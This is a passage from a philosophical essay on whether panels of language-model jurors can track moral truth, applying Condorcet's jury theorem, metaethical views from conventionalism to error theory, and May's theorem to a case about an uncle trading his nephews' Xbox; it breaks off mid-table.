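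Polls don't directly measure the majoritarian fact either, because people can misjudge what their own values recommend. A woman who cares above all that children learn honesty might approve of the trade, then change her mind if she learned that confiscation teaches children to hide things. Researchers could reduce such mistakes by informing people before polling them. Baurmann and Brennan (2009), in *What Should the Voter Know?*, describe a method that the philosopher Alvin Goldman recommends for elections. A representative sample of citizens debates the issues with the candidates for several days, and pollsters then record their opinions. In a smaller version, participants could listen to the uncle and the boys' mother.

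The sample must also be large enough. If a community splits 60 to 40 and a researcher asks twenty people chosen at random, the minority view wins about 13 percent of the time and ties about 12 percent of the time. The twenty annotators in the Xbox study would therefore make a poor answer key for close cases, even if they had all come from one community.

Horn sets a stricter condition, requiring epistemic democrats who rely on Condorcet to hold that policies are correct or incorrect independently of what citizens want at any given time. This would rule out majoritarianism. The mathematics requires less, since what most Portuguese people valued last month is a fixed enough standard for a panel that votes today. Horn's condition makes more sense as a requirement about the purpose of a verdict, because a jury that detects what most people value cannot also tell them that they value the wrong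 things.

### What better judges would hold

Constructivists hold that a moral claim is true if suitable agents would agree to it under suitable conditions. In the best-known version, the philosopher John Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know what place they would have in it. For the Xbox, we can ask which rule about gifts people would accept if they did not know whether they would be the giver, the parent or the child. They would hardly let adults take back anything at will, since they might be the child, or put gifts beyond all discipline, since they might be the parent. They might agree to allow confiscation for a month after a fair warning, and the uncle's permanent trade would break that rule.

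Here the jury would be estimating the outcome of a hypothetical agreement among suitable agents. A researcher could check the estimate by having real people choose a rule before they learn which role they will play. Their choice would be evidence of what the suitable agents would agree to, but not proof, because real participants may be stubborn, tired or badly informed in ways that those agents are not.

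Other constructivist views rely on agreements that people have actually reached, which are much easier to check. Suppose the uncle's family had already agreed that a console would be taken away after two ignored warnings. The jury then has to interpret that agreement, and the family can say whether the jury understood it.

Ideal-observer theories replace the agreement with a single judge. In Roderick Firth's 1952 version, an act is right if it would be approved by an observer who knew all the non-moral facts, could vividly imagine everyone's experience, and was disinterested, dispassionate and consistent. A model jury would be estimating the reaction of a judge who does not exist, but one can move the jurors closer to that judge's position and see whether their verdict holds. The four models in the Xbox case read a short summary. If reading the uncle's whole post changed their verdict, one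 should not treat the original as the verdict a fully informed judge would give. One can also swap the roles of uncle and mother where the difference should not matter. A juror who condemns only one of them for the same conduct isn't impartial. Passing both tests does not prove that a juror is right.

Two observers who know all the facts and have no stake might still disagree because one cares more about loyalty and the other about discipline. A defender of ideal observer theory can add conditions until only one of them counts as ideal, but those conditions may already contain the moral conclusion that the observer was supposed to supply. Otherwise, the defender has to accept that some questions have no single answer. Constructivists face the same choice when they describe their suitable agents. Whoever writes that description for a model jury therefore does part of the judging before any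 juror votes.

Realists can accept that an ideal observer would always be right while denying that the observer's approval makes acts right. This difference doesn't affect the jury theorem's calculations. If one ideal observer sets the standard for all countries, ideal observer theory also faces Schamberger's objection to realism, because legislatures that reliably tracked that observer's approval ought to agree.

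### The vote must not make the standard

If the standard for a correct verdict is a community's convention or majority opinion, it must specify a date, because communities change their minds, whereas a standard based on an ideal observer's approval needs no date. In either case, the panel's own vote must not determine the standard.

Few designers would openly let a panel's verdict define the correct answer, since even jurors who toss coins would then be competent. But a designer could reach the same result by arguing that language models are well read and have no stake in human quarrels, so they are the agents whose agreement makes moral claims true. Suppose five models vote three to two that the uncle did wrong. On this account, he did wrong. If the designer then adds two models that both vote "acceptable", the trade becomes acceptable, although nothing about the uncle, the boys or the console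 has changed. The designer could reply that the models' votes are only evidence of what suitable agents would agree to. That restores an independent standard, but the designer then needs a reason to think that these models resemble those agents.

A panel's verdicts can also change the standard they are judged against, even if that standard was independent when the panel voted. For example, a popular advice service might publish a model jury's verdicts on family disputes. If readers absorb them, a survey five years later could find that the community's norms match the verdicts almost perfectly. That match would not show that the jury was competent, because the survey would also have matched the opposite verdicts if readers had absorbed those instead. A jury tracks the truth only if it would have reached a different verdict had the truth been different, and here the verdicts shaped the norms.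 Researchers can avoid the problem by surveying the community before the service publishes anything, or by surveying people who have never used it.

People can create norms by voting. If a family votes to make gifts conditional, gifts in that family are conditional from then on. This is a good way to make a rule, but no family member could be more or less *competent* at detecting the rule during the vote, because it didn't exist yet. Only later juries, asked what the family's rule is, can be reliable about it.

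### One truth per voter

Majoritarianism has its own jury theorem, which began as a theory of elections. Goldman thinks voters should ask which candidate would bring about better results from their own point of view. Baurmann and Brennan explain that these results include employment, crime and the cost of living, and that a voter's ends can be selfish or altruistic. Two voters can therefore give opposite answers and both be right. If all voters know the answer to their own question, majority rule in a two-candidate election gives most citizens the results they prefer.

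List and Spiekermann (2016), in *The Condorcet jury theorem and voter-specific truth*, showed how to derive Goldman's thesis from Condorcet's mathematics. They replaced Condorcet's single truth with one truth for each voter, and defined a voter's competence as the probability of voting in line with that voter's own truth. The "overall" truth is the option that is correct for most voters, and it exists only because the individual truths do. The generalised theorem requires roughly Condorcet's conditions, and it also assumes that the share of voters for whom this option is correct stays the same as the electorate grows. The probability that the majority chooses this option then rises towards certainty. Nicholas Miller, a political scientist, had developed a similar idea in 1986 for voters who judge their own interests.

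Ahissar, in *Epistemic Perspectives on Democratic Participation, Freedom and Empowerment*, calls these truths relative, in contrast to universal truths such as a defendant's guilt, and gives the chance that a randomly chosen voter votes for the option that is correct for most people. Let *q* be the share of people for whom that option, A, is correct, and *r* everyone's competence. Votes for A come from people whose truth is A and who vote correctly, and from people whose truth is B and who make a mistake:

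$$qr+(1-q)(1-r)=\tfrac12+2\left(q-\tfrac12\right)\left(r-\tfrac12\right).$$

Suppose A is the truth for 60 percent of people, and everyone has competence 0.6, meaning a 0.6 chance of voting for their own truth. A's expected share of the vote is then 0.52, with 0.36 from people who vote for A correctly and 0.16 from people who vote for it by mistake.

So a twenty-point lead in the share of people for whom A is correct becomes a four-point lead in the votes. This is because A's lead depends on the product on the right-hand side of the formula, which multiplies the amounts by which the majority's share and the voters' competence exceed one half, and both amounts are only 0.1. The table gives the probability that A wins when the jurors are a random sample of the community and vote independently.

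| Jurors | One shared truth, competence 0.6 | Truth A for 60 percent, competence 0.9 | Truth A for 60 percent, competence 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.733 | 0.690 | 0.549 |
| 101 | 0.979 | 0.948 | 0.657 |
| 1,001 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 | 0.897 |

A majority of nine jurors with competence 0.6 is useful if they are all looking for the same answer, but it is hardly better than a coin toss if each juror has a separate truth. This problem matters for panels of ordinary size but not for electorates of millions.

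The example also assumes that both sides are equally competent. Ahissar points out that a minority voter who votes correctly moves the result away from what is correct for most people. The minority may also be better informed. Suppose the 60 percent have competence 0.6 and the 40 percent have competence 0.9. A's expected share is now 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.40, so a large electorate will almost certainly choose B, even though every voter does better than chance and their average competence is 0.72.

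Dietrich and Spiekermann raise two further difficulties in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The overall truth depends on how many people an option is correct for, not on how much it matters to them. If six neighbours would slightly enjoy a street party and four would lose a night's sleep before work, the party is correct for most of them but may well be the wrong decision. One could instead add up how good each option is for each person, roughly as utilitarians recommend, but a simple majority vote is not designed to find that sum.

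The other difficulty is that the overall truth can change as voters join. If A is correct for two out of three voters, it is the collectively correct option. If two people join for whom B is correct, B becomes the collectively correct option, even though nobody has changed their mind or learned anything. It makes little sense to ask whether five voters are more reliable than three if the correct answer differs between the two groups, so one has to fix the population first and treat the jury as a sample from it.

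An individual's own truth can also be unsettled. Baurmann and Brennan describe a self-interested citizen who wants low taxes, unless they would lead to social turmoil that leaves him worse off. He cannot know at the start of a term of office which conditions will hold. He also cannot be sure how he will judge the results, so "from my point of view" could mean his point of view today or a later one.

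### Whose truth does a model's vote track?

Goldman's question presupposes a voter with ends that the outcome can serve or frustrate, and it is disputed whether language models have any. It is also hard to say what it would mean for the uncle's trade to be right from a model's standpoint. If a model has no truth of its own, its vote has nothing to match, and its competence in List and Spiekermann's sense is undefined. If models do have values, the theorem applies, but a large panel would find what is correct for most models, which few people asking about the uncle want to know.

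The truths in question presumably belong to people, so a model's vote has to represent somebody. Developers might let each person choose a model to vote on their behalf, which differs from having models simulate people's opinions. Ahissar's analysis of elected representatives shows that such delegation can make votes less accurate. Suppose again that A is correct for 60 percent of a community, and that people can choose between one model that serves the majority's goals and one that serves the minority's. Each model votes correctly for the goals it serves nine times in ten. If people pick the model that suits them with probability 0.6, a delegated vote goes to A with probability 0.516. That is slightly worse than the 0.52 they would achieve by judging the case themselves with competence 0.6, although the models are far better judges than they are. Some people choose the wrong model, and those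 who choose the right one still lose some accuracy to its mistakes.

Delegation helps in this example once people pick the right model more than 62.5 percent of the time. That seems achievable, since it may be easier to recognise a model that shares one's aims than to judge a complicated case. But if everyone who picks the same model gets the same vote from it, adding voters soon stops making the verdict more accurate. The model that most people pick determines the verdict, so the community gets the wrong answer whenever that model errs, which happens one time in ten.

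If a model isn't assigned to a particular person, its vote presumably reflects some mixture of the views of the people who wrote its training texts and those who rated its answers. Nobody has a list of these people. Even if the vote tracked what is correct for most of them, they may not resemble the uncle's community.

The simplest solution is to ask every model what is correct for most people in a named community, rather than what is true for the model itself. The community question has the same answer for every juror, so Condorcet's original theorem applies. Dietrich and Spiekermann regard it as an open question whether democracies find the collective truth more easily when voters judge it directly or when they vote on their individual truths. In the example above, asking directly does better if jurors are right more than 52 percent of the time. But their errors may be less independent,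 because people often misjudge their own interests for private reasons, whereas models estimating public opinion may all share the same false impression.

### Voters who answer different questions

Schamberger's second argument is that conventionalism and majoritarianism do not help the defender of democracy either. He grants that both supply a standard that does not depend on the vote, and that legislators could be competent at applying it, since they regularly discuss values, get advice from social scientists, and see opinion polls on what most people want. But he doubts that they vote by that standard.

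Some legislators try to follow the prevailing norms, and some see themselves as delegates and follow majority opinion. Many vote for whatever they think serves the country, some follow their conscience, as certain constitutions require, and others follow their party. Political theorists call this the mixed-motivation problem. If correctness means agreement with prevailing norms, a legislator who votes by conscience fails one of the theorem's conditions, but which one depends on how we describe her. If we take her vote as her honest answer to the question of what the norms recommend, she is sincere but probably not competent, because she never considered that question. If we suppose that she knows what the norms recommend and votes for something else, she is competent but not sincere. Schamberger allows that her conscience may sometimes favour the same option as the norms, but he thinks this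 is probably rare.

Much of the argument depends on that last claim, which looks too strong. With two options, even a vote unrelated to the norms will agree with them about half the time. People also usually acquire their consciences in the community whose norms are at issue.

Suppose five members of a panel of nine estimate the prevailing norm, each correctly with probability 0.8, while four vote by conscience. If the four votes are as good as coin tosses, the majority matches the norm 87 percent of the time. That is noticeably worse than the 98 percent it would reach if all nine estimated the norm, but still better than any single member. If the four instead share one conscience and always vote together, and it agrees with the norm in half of all cases, the majority is right only 66 percent of the time, because whenever conscience and norm diverge, all five other members must estimate the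 norm correctly to outvote the four. If their shared conscience agrees with the norm in nine cases out of ten, the figure is 93 percent.

So mixed motives alone need not stop majorities from tracking the truth. They do the most damage when many voters answer the *same* wrong question and its answer often differs from the answer to the right one. Parties and social classes could easily create this situation, which gives Schamberger a better argument than the claim that coincidences are rare. To assess this argument, we would need to know how far legislators' consciences and party lines diverge from the community's norms, which surely varies by issue.

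### A verdict that nobody can criticise

Schamberger raises another objection, which would hold even if all voters answered the right question. Where the community's norms condemn same-sex marriage, a conventionalist has to regard a legal ban as correct, even if she approves of same-sex marriage and lives in a country that has legalised it. A majoritarian has to say the same wherever most citizens disapprove. It would be odd to call a decision correct and then condemn it. Conventionalists and majoritarians can therefore criticise such a law only internally, for instance by saying that it no longer reflects people's values. Schamberger accepts that this criticism can be effective, but says that people who call a law unjust usually mean something else.

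Conventionalists can reply that internal criticism reaches further than he suggests. A community's values are more general than its verdicts, so a practice that nearly everybody accepts can still violate them. Reformers often argue this way when they ask why a country that professes equality denies it to some of its citizens. But this works only where the community already professes a value that the practice violates. On this view, a reformer who calls for equality in a community that rejects it outright is mistaken about what is right there.

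The majoritarian has a different reply. Goodin and Spiekermann's version concerns what a divided community should adopt, and each person keeps her own standpoint. A member of the minority can consistently say that the community was right to adopt the majority's answer and that the answer is wrong by her own values. She probably wants to say that the majority's values are worse than hers, but this view does not let her say so unless she can invoke one of the constraints against tyranny.

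The objection has less force against constructivism and ideal-observer theory. On these views, whole communities can approve of what a fully informed and impartial judge would condemn, so a critic can sincerely say that everyone is wrong. But this also means that no survey can show whether the critic is right.

The loss has practical consequences for a model jury. Suppose developers score models against a community's prevailing norms and keep the highest scorers. Any model that condemns a practice the community accepts loses points, whether it has misunderstood the norms or noticed something wrong with them. The resulting jury may be extremely reliable about what the norms are, but anyone who asks it whether those norms are just will be asking jurors chosen for agreeing with them.

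### One prompt for every juror

Nobody can make all legislators vote on the same question for the same reason, but the developer of a model jury can give every juror an identical instruction, such as to judge by the moral norms that most people in Portugal share today. The instruction replaces separate personal truths with one truth for the whole panel, and models have no constituents or party whips. This is a good reply to Schamberger, and it means that model juries avoid the most obvious way in which legislators depart from what the theorem requires.

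It works only if the instruction has one clear meaning. Dietrich and Spiekermann observe in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that voters in a presidential election may not know whether they should choose the candidate who best promotes the public good or the one who best satisfies citizens' preferences. When a question is ambiguous, so is the standard for a correct answer. The instruction that Yuan and colleagues gave their models is ambiguous too. One model could read it as asking for the majority's opinion, while another could try to balance the full range of people's views. The instruction also doesn't specify which country "the public" refers to, which mattered in the case of the former fiancée's cat, where the Asian and European annotators disagreed. Jurors who interpret the instruction differently are again answering different questions.

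A model may also fail to follow a clear instruction, for example by giving the verdict its training favours and labelling it "Portuguese". Researchers can test for this by keeping the case fixed and changing the community to one whose norms they know to be different. If the verdict never changes, the model isn't tracking norms. If it changes, the model may still be relying on a stereotype, so the new verdict needs checking too.

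A model can follow the instruction faithfully and still know little about the community, especially if its members wrote little of the text used to train it. Surveys can reveal this ignorance, which gives conventionalists and majoritarians an advantage over realists. But a jury is useful only for cases that no survey has covered, and people who rely on it are assuming that it does about as well on those cases as on the surveyed ones.

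A misleading word in the shared instruction can mislead all nine jurors at once, just as the shared summary could have done in the Xbox case. Developers could vary the wording from juror to juror so that such errors are less likely to coincide, but the more the wordings differ, the greater the risk that the jurors are no longer answering the same question.

The person who writes the jurors' instruction also chooses the moral theory, and the jurors' votes cannot show that the choice was right. If nine models judge the uncle by Portuguese norms, their verdicts will not reflect any unfairness to children in those norms, because the instruction doesn't ask about it. If the models instead try to judge as a fully informed and impartial observer would, their verdicts can reflect that unfairness, but no survey of Portugal can establish whether they are right.

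## Expressivism and error theory: can a verdict be correct without moral facts?

Norms, majority opinions and ideal observers all give a jury something to find out, but expressivism seems to leave it nothing. If calling the uncle's trade immoral only expresses disapproval, a vote for "immoral" is more like booing than reporting a fact. A. J. Ayer, an early expressivist, held in 1936 that "stealing is wrong" expresses nothing that could be true or false. If he was right, no verdict on the Xbox could be correct. The jury theorem would then not apply, because it defines competence by how often a juror votes for the correct option.

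### Earning the word "true"

Ordinary people often call moral claims true or false, so most expressivists today want to avoid Ayer's conclusion. In the 1980s the British philosopher Simon Blackburn began a programme he calls quasi-realism, which aims to show that expressivists are entitled to say what realists say about moral truth and error without believing in the realists' moral facts. Blackburn's *An Ethical Dialogue* presents the issue as a conversation among a realist, an expressivist and a quasi-realist. The American philosopher Allan Gibbard has much the same aim, but he treats moral judgments as plans. On this account, people who disagree about the uncle disagree about what to do and whom to resent.

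Quasi-realism starts from a minimal theory of truth, as Bex-Priestley (2018) explains in *Error and the Limits of Quasi-Realism*. To judge that a claim is true is simply to judge the claim. If someone who calls theft wrong is expressing disapproval of it, she expresses the same disapproval again when she adds that this is true or a fact. If a belief is just a judgment that can be true or false, moral judgments are beliefs. Expressivists can even read "torture is wrong whatever anyone thinks of it" as disapproval of torture in all circumstances, including those in which we like it.

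This is enough to define a correct vote. A juror is correct about the Xbox if it votes "immoral" and the trade was immoral, or votes "acceptable" and the trade was acceptable. A realist takes "the trade was immoral" as a report and a quasi-realist takes it as an expression of disapproval, but both can use this definition. The definition also works for jurors without attitudes, since a label can be correct even if the model that produced it disapproves of nothing.

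The minimal theory also supplies a process-independent standard. "The trade was immoral, whatever the panel says" expresses disapproval that would remain even if all nine jurors approved. A quasi-realist can test whether a juror's verdicts track the truth. Suppose someone thinks the trade was acceptable because the boys had been warned repeatedly. That person can remove the warnings from the story and see whether a juror switches to "immoral". If so, the verdict has changed where, in that person's view, the truth has changed.

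Probabilities are harder for quasi-realists to explain. The theorem needs statements such as "the trade was probably immoral", and confidence can't just be strength of disapproval, because a person can be certain that the trade was slightly wrong or half convinced that it was very wrong. In *Fallibility for Expressivists*, Beddor separates the two by treating the judgment that an act is wrong as a plan to blame people for it. The severity of the blame corresponds to how wrong the act is, and the firmness of the plan corresponds to the person's confidence. The theorem also requires degrees of planning to obey the laws of probability. Beddor thinks there is a good case that they do but concedes that much of it is debatable. If that case fails, quasi-realists can still call a vote correct, but they can't use the theorem to calculate anything.

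### Competence as a moral stance

Suppose a model has judged ten family disputes, including the Xbox case, and Dora and Emil both know all its verdicts. Dora agrees with seven, so she must say the model was right seven times in ten. Emil agrees with three, so he must say it was right three times in ten. If they expect nine independent jurors to do equally well on similar cases, Dora will predict a correct majority 90 percent of the time and Emil 10 percent. Their estimates differ because they disagree about at least four of the disputes, and learning more about the model will not settle that disagreement.

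Realists can't avoid this entirely, because nobody can score a juror on moral questions without accepting some moral answers. But for a realist, Dora's answers are her attempt to identify moral facts, and those facts determine whether the model is reliable, whatever she thinks. A quasi-realist who calls the model reliable adds only a moral judgment of the cases to the record of its votes. They endorse most of the model's verdicts and express a readiness to be guided by similar ones. Dora therefore can't use a competence score as neutral evidence to persuade Emil.

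The method that Yuan and colleagues used on the Xbox case includes a hidden variable for what they call the "true" moral acceptability of each case. A quasi-realist could remove the quotation marks, but the variable would then stand for a moral claim that readers can reject. Anyone who sides with the twenty annotators would say that the method put the uncle's trade on the wrong side of the line between acceptable and unacceptable. They would also have reason to doubt the reliability estimates, which depend on how well each model fits the pooled view.

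A quasi-realist still has to explain why any juror should do better than chance. The philosopher Sharon Street raises a similar question about people, as Lenman (2014) recounts in *Gibbardian Humility*. Evolution shaped our moral tendencies. If that process did not track mind-independent moral truths, we have no reason to think our judgments match them, and Street finds it scientifically indefensible to suppose that it did. One could ask the same question about models and their training.

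Gibbard replies that quasi-realists should imitate only a "tempered" realism, which sets standards for trusting a moral judgment but doesn't treat it fully as an indicator of separate facts. That answers Street, but it fits the jury theorem badly because the formula for vote margins treats each vote fully as an indicator, like a medical test result. A tempered realist can trust calm, well-informed jurors more than hasty ones, but has much less reason to assign them a specific probability of being right, such as 0.6.

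### Can a quasi-realist be deeply wrong?

People often say, "I think this is wrong, but I might be mistaken." Blackburn explains this doubt as the thought that I may lack some qualities we admire, such as information, sensitivity, imagination and coherence, and that I might change my mind if I gained them.

Egan, in *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error* (2007), argued that this explanation breaks down for the deepest kind of error. A moral belief is stable if its holder would keep it through every series of changes they would regard as improvements. Imagine a Caligula with perfectly coherent values who thinks torture is fine and would never accept as an improvement any change that made him doubt it. His belief is stable and mistaken, and a quasi-realist can say so. But she can't say that one of her own beliefs might be both. On Blackburn's explanation, she would be saying that the belief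 would survive every change she counts as an improvement, and also that it might not. So she must think that other people can make this kind of error but she cannot, even though Blackburn himself had called it "unpardonably smug" to exempt oneself from error.

Blackburn replied that Egan had confused changes that *are* improvements with changes that the believer would *regard* as improvements. If a belief is false, replacing it with the truth is an improvement, even if the believer would never see it as one. Beddor objects that this is circular, because it explains error as what improvement would remove and then explains improvement as the removal of error.

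On Beddor's own account, "I might be mistaken" expresses less than full confidence. Someone can be unsure whether eating meat is wrong even if she assumes her view would survive every improvement, just as a student can know everything about careers in surgery and philosophy and still feel torn between them. This reply requires the fewest additions, since quasi-realists already need to make sense of moral confidence to use the jury theorem.

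Ridge (2015), in *I Might Be Fundamentally Mistaken*, distinguishes what would happen from what could. I can be confident that my pen would fall if I dropped it, without completely ruling out that it might float. I can also be confident that no improvement would change my mind about torture, without ruling out that one could. Egan's problem returns only for people who are absolutely certain that no possible improvement could change their minds, and Ridge blames their certainty, not their expressivism. Intelligent philosophers have argued that nothing is good or bad, and he thinks it would be arrogant to give that view no chance.

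Bex-Priestley thinks that Egan's argument succeeds but does little harm to expressivism. An expressivist who doubts all her moral beliefs must still accept that if one of them were stable, it would be true. She can doubt any belief she holds, but she can't coherently think that her false beliefs are beyond correction.

Lenman treats smugness as a vice in how people handle disagreement rather than in what they believe. They avoid it by demanding no more openness from others than they show themselves, a standard that treats both sides alike. When beings are so alien that no argument could persuade either side, Lenman sees little point in insisting that they are wrong. Gamester (2021) also weakens the claim to be right, by appealing to indeterminacy when two reasonable outlooks disagree fundamentally.

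### When the panel contradicts a firm conviction

Suppose Emil is firmly convinced that the trade was acceptable, and nine models unanimously call it immoral. If his conviction is stable, Bex-Priestley's conclusion implies that the panel is wrong. Its verdict could correct him only by leading to changes he would count as improvements, for instance by making him notice something about the boys he had overlooked. A realist must also allow that the panel may have detected a truth Emil could never come to see.

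But Emil can't be sure that his conviction is stable, so he isn't justified in ignoring the vote. His guarantee against being cut off from the truth also doesn't extend to the models. Bex-Priestley accepts that guarantee only for oneself and says that one has to inspect other people to find out whether they resemble Caligula. A quasi-realist would have to inspect each model on the jury in the same way, by judging its verdicts.

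For Ridge and Beddor, the vote can affect whatever doubt Emil has. The table applies Bayes's theorem to the 9–0 vote for "immoral". In the second column, he knows that each juror has competence 0.6. In the last two, he thinks before the vote that there is an 80 percent chance that all the jurors have competence 0.6 and a 20 percent chance that they all have 0.4.

| Confidence that the trade was acceptable, before the vote | After the vote, competence known | After the vote, competence uncertain | Chance, after the vote, that the jurors are worse than a coin |
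|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 19% | 71% | 65% |
| 99% | 72% | 96% | 87% |
| 99.9% | 96% | 99.6% | 90% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 91% |

If Emil trusts the jurors completely and has ordinary doubts about his own view, he should change his mind. If he is even modestly suspicious of them and firmly convinced of his view, a unanimous verdict against it mostly lowers his opinion of the panel. This arithmetic is the same for realists and quasi-realists. The last row shows the attitude Ridge condemns, since no panel of any size could change the mind of someone who is certain.

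Lenman quotes Gibbard's warning against the opposite fault. A person whom nobody can persuade gains little from moral discussion, but someone who gives in to every demand made in the name of morality is easy to manipulate. A panel that returns only a label encourages this second fault, because it gives Emil no reasons to weigh and takes no account of his. If he adopted its verdicts anyway, whoever wrote the jurors' instruction could steer his moral views. The panel would be more useful to him if it explained its verdicts. If the clash is one of Gamester's indeterminate cases, neither Emil nor the panel is determinately right, and the theorem doesn't apply because there is no correct option.

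### If every moral verdict is false

The Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie, who set out the best-known error theory in 1977, agreed with realists about what moral claims mean. To call the trade wrong is to say that it conflicts with an objective value, one that gives people reasons whatever they want. Mackie thought that no such values exist, because they would be unlike anything else in the universe and we would need a special faculty to detect them. On his view, moral claims are meant to state truths, but all of them are false. The minimal theory of truth doesn't help here, because error theorists reject the claim that the trade was wrong, as well as refusing to call it true.

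How error theory affects a jury depends on what "acceptable" means. If it means that morality permits the trade, then that claim and the claim that morality forbids it are both false. Since neither option is correct, no juror can vote correctly, and Condorcet's jury theorem does not apply, however large the panel is.

If "acceptable" means only "not immoral", it is the correct label for every act, including the trade, so a model that always answers "acceptable" has perfect competence. The annotators were right to accept what the uncle did, but they would have been equally right to accept it if he had sold his nephews. A juror cannot track the truth on either reading, because the correct label, if there is one, never changes from case to case.

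Harrop turns the point about negation against Mackie. If "the trade was wrong" is false, then "the trade was not wrong" should be true. If that second sentence is also a moral claim, then not all moral claims are false. The natural reply is that "not wrong" makes no moral claim and only denies that the trade has a certain property. Harrop considers ways of rewriting the denial and finds the error theorist's defences of them insufficient.

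Error theorists can keep using moral language. The philosopher Richard Joyce suggests that morality may be a useful fiction. It is correct that Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street in the stories, although no such detective existed. A jury could likewise be right about what a shared moral fiction implies for the uncle. But that fiction may not determine what an uncle is allowed to do with an Xbox, just as the stories don't determine what Holmes ate on his tenth birthday. Where the moral fiction does determine an answer, the jury is estimating what a community's shared practice implies, much as it would be under conventionalism.

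*Why Moral Error Theorists Should Become Revisionary Moral Expressivists* (2015) recommends replacing moral beliefs with attitudes that don't aim at truth. People could still disagree, reason and be moved to act, without making false moral claims. A panel's verdict would then be a tally of attitudes, or of imitations of them, and no option would be correct. Blackburn's minimal truth might allow the revised verdicts to be correct, but one claimed advantage of the proposal is that such attitudes are neither true nor false.

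### Is there anything to benchmark against?

In AI research, a benchmark is a set of test cases with a way of scoring models on them. LaCroix and Luccioni (2022) argue in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* that nobody can build one for ethics. Scoring requires a ground truth, so researchers who score models on ethics tacitly assume that moral facts exist and that we have access to them. Expressivists and error theorists deny this. LaCroix and Luccioni conclude that if moral realism is false, there is nothing to score models against.

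The main example is the Moral Machine Experiment, an online game in which people choose whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, reports that the experiment had collected nearly 40 million data points by the time its results appeared. A month later, some of its creators proposed a voting-based system that would automate such decisions by aggregating people's opinions, even without "ground-truth principles". LaCroix objects that this uses survey data as a proxy for moral facts. Using dilemmas makes the problem worse, because philosophers design them to expose tensions between principles and to have no right answer.

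The objection to treating survey answers as moral facts is sound against anyone who doesn't believe that majority opinion makes acts right. The step from "realism is false" to "there is no ground truth" is weaker, because views on which moral truth depends on people reject realism and still supply a standard. Quasi-realism also supplies one, in its own way. LaCroix and Luccioni list Blackburn among the philosophers for whom ethics may be a network of attitudes that we project onto the world, but they don't consider his attempt to justify calling moral judgments true on that view. A developer who labels torturing animals for fun as wrong, and marks down models that approve of it, is making a moral claim and checking whether the models agree. Expressivism allows this, as long as the developer doesn't present the score as a measurement that people with other moral views are bound to accept.

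Under error theory, the claim holds for a benchmark that asks which acts are really right and wrong. Realism isn't enough to make scoring possible either, because moral facts that nobody can identify can't be used as an answer key.

LaCroix and Luccioni recommend that researchers speak of values rather than ethics, because values are plainly relative, so people have to ask whose they are. Even an error theorist can measure agreement with the stated values of a named group. But this changes the question, because when Dora says that a model misjudged the uncle, she means that he did nothing wrong, not that the model departed from her values or anyone else's.

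They also argue that benchmarking ethics would be impossible even if realism were true, because the world contains more situations than any dataset. This long tail, as they call it, is a real problem. If one kind of dilemma makes up one case in 10,000, a random benchmark of 1,000 cases will omit it about 90 percent of the time, yet a system that handles a million cases will meet it about a hundred times. They add that a chess program in an unfamiliar position can only lose a game, while a system in an unfamiliar moral situation can hurt people. That is a good reason not to treat a high score as a guarantee. But medical benchmarks also miss rare cases, and a diagnosis can still be scored as right or wrong.

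## The social choice reading: a vote with no answer to find

An error theorist on a hospital ethics committee may think that every claim about what morality requires is false, but she still has to vote, because the committee must adopt some policy and its members disagree. Much of social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences or judgments into one decision, suits her position because it doesn't assume that one option is correct.

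If moral questions have no true answers, a majority verdict resembles friends voting on where to eat. No restaurant is the true answer, so a vote for the Thai place is evidence only of what the voter wants. The friends can still choose fairly or unfairly, and a majority vote appeals to them because it gives each the same say. Likewise, a majority verdict on the uncle's Xbox trade would combine opinions, and its merit would be its fairness to the people who hold them.

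### May's theorem

In 1952 the American mathematician Kenneth May proved that majority rule is the only way of deciding between two options that meets four conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* lists them, and in plain words they are:

- Universal domain: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of votes, however divided the voters are.
- Anonymity: if two voters swap ballots, the result stays the same, so it matters how many people voted for an option but not which people.
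- Neutrality: if every voter changes sides, the result changes sides too, so neither option has a built-in advantage.
- Positive responsiveness: a voter who switches to an option never harms its chances, and if the result was a tie, the switch breaks it in that option's favour.

A panel of nine jurors illustrates the proof. By anonymity, only the number of votes on each side matters. Suppose a rule returned "acceptable" or a tie when five jurors voted "immoral" and four voted "acceptable". By neutrality, it would have to return "immoral" or a tie when the numbers were reversed. If one juror then switched from "acceptable" to "immoral", there would be five votes for "immoral", and the verdict would either change from "immoral" to "acceptable" or remain a tie. Positive responsiveness forbids both. So five votes must be enough for "immoral", and any larger number must be enough too. With three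 voters, there are 6,561 possible rules for turning ballots into a win for one side or a tie, and only majority rule meets all four conditions.

This argument does not rely on there being a correct answer, so jurors are equally entitled to majority rule whether they would be right four times in ten or nine times in ten if there were moral facts.

The theorem is only as persuasive as its conditions, and neutrality is doubtful for moral accusations. Criminal courts often require more than a bare majority to convict, because they presume the defendant is innocent. Someone could reasonably want the same protection before a panel publicly declares that a named person acted immorally.

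Majority rule also has a utilitarian defence that does not depend on the vote detecting moral facts. If every voter gains equally from being on the winning side, majority rule leaves the fewest people disappointed. When some care much more than others, total benefit is greatest if each person's vote is weighted in proportion to their stake, according to a result by Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010) reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In the earlier street party example, if the six neighbours who would slightly enjoy the party have a stake of 1 each and the four who would lose a night's sleep have a stake of 3 each, the party loses by 12 to 6.

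Jurors may also give grades instead of votes. The annotators in the Xbox study rated the uncle's behaviour from 1 (totally immoral) to 6 (totally moral), and the researchers counted 4 or more as acceptable. If three people choose 5 and two choose 1, the average is 3.4, which falls on the immoral side of the scale even though most of the group finds the behaviour acceptable. The median, or middle rating, is 5. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, judge the median better overall than the average. It is the only grade that one majority considers not too high and another not too low. Voters can't bring the median closer to their own view by exaggerating, whereas someone who thinks the trade deserves a 3 can pull an average down by reporting a 1.

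### Three options and a cycle

May's theorem covers only two options. With three, majorities can contradict one another even if every voter is consistent, as Condorcet also discovered. For example, three jurors might rank three things the uncle could have done with the console: trade it, hand it to the boys' mother, or leave it with the boys.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
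| Juror 1 | Mother | Trade | Leave |
| Juror 2 | Trade | Leave | Mother |
| Juror 3 | Leave | Mother | Trade |

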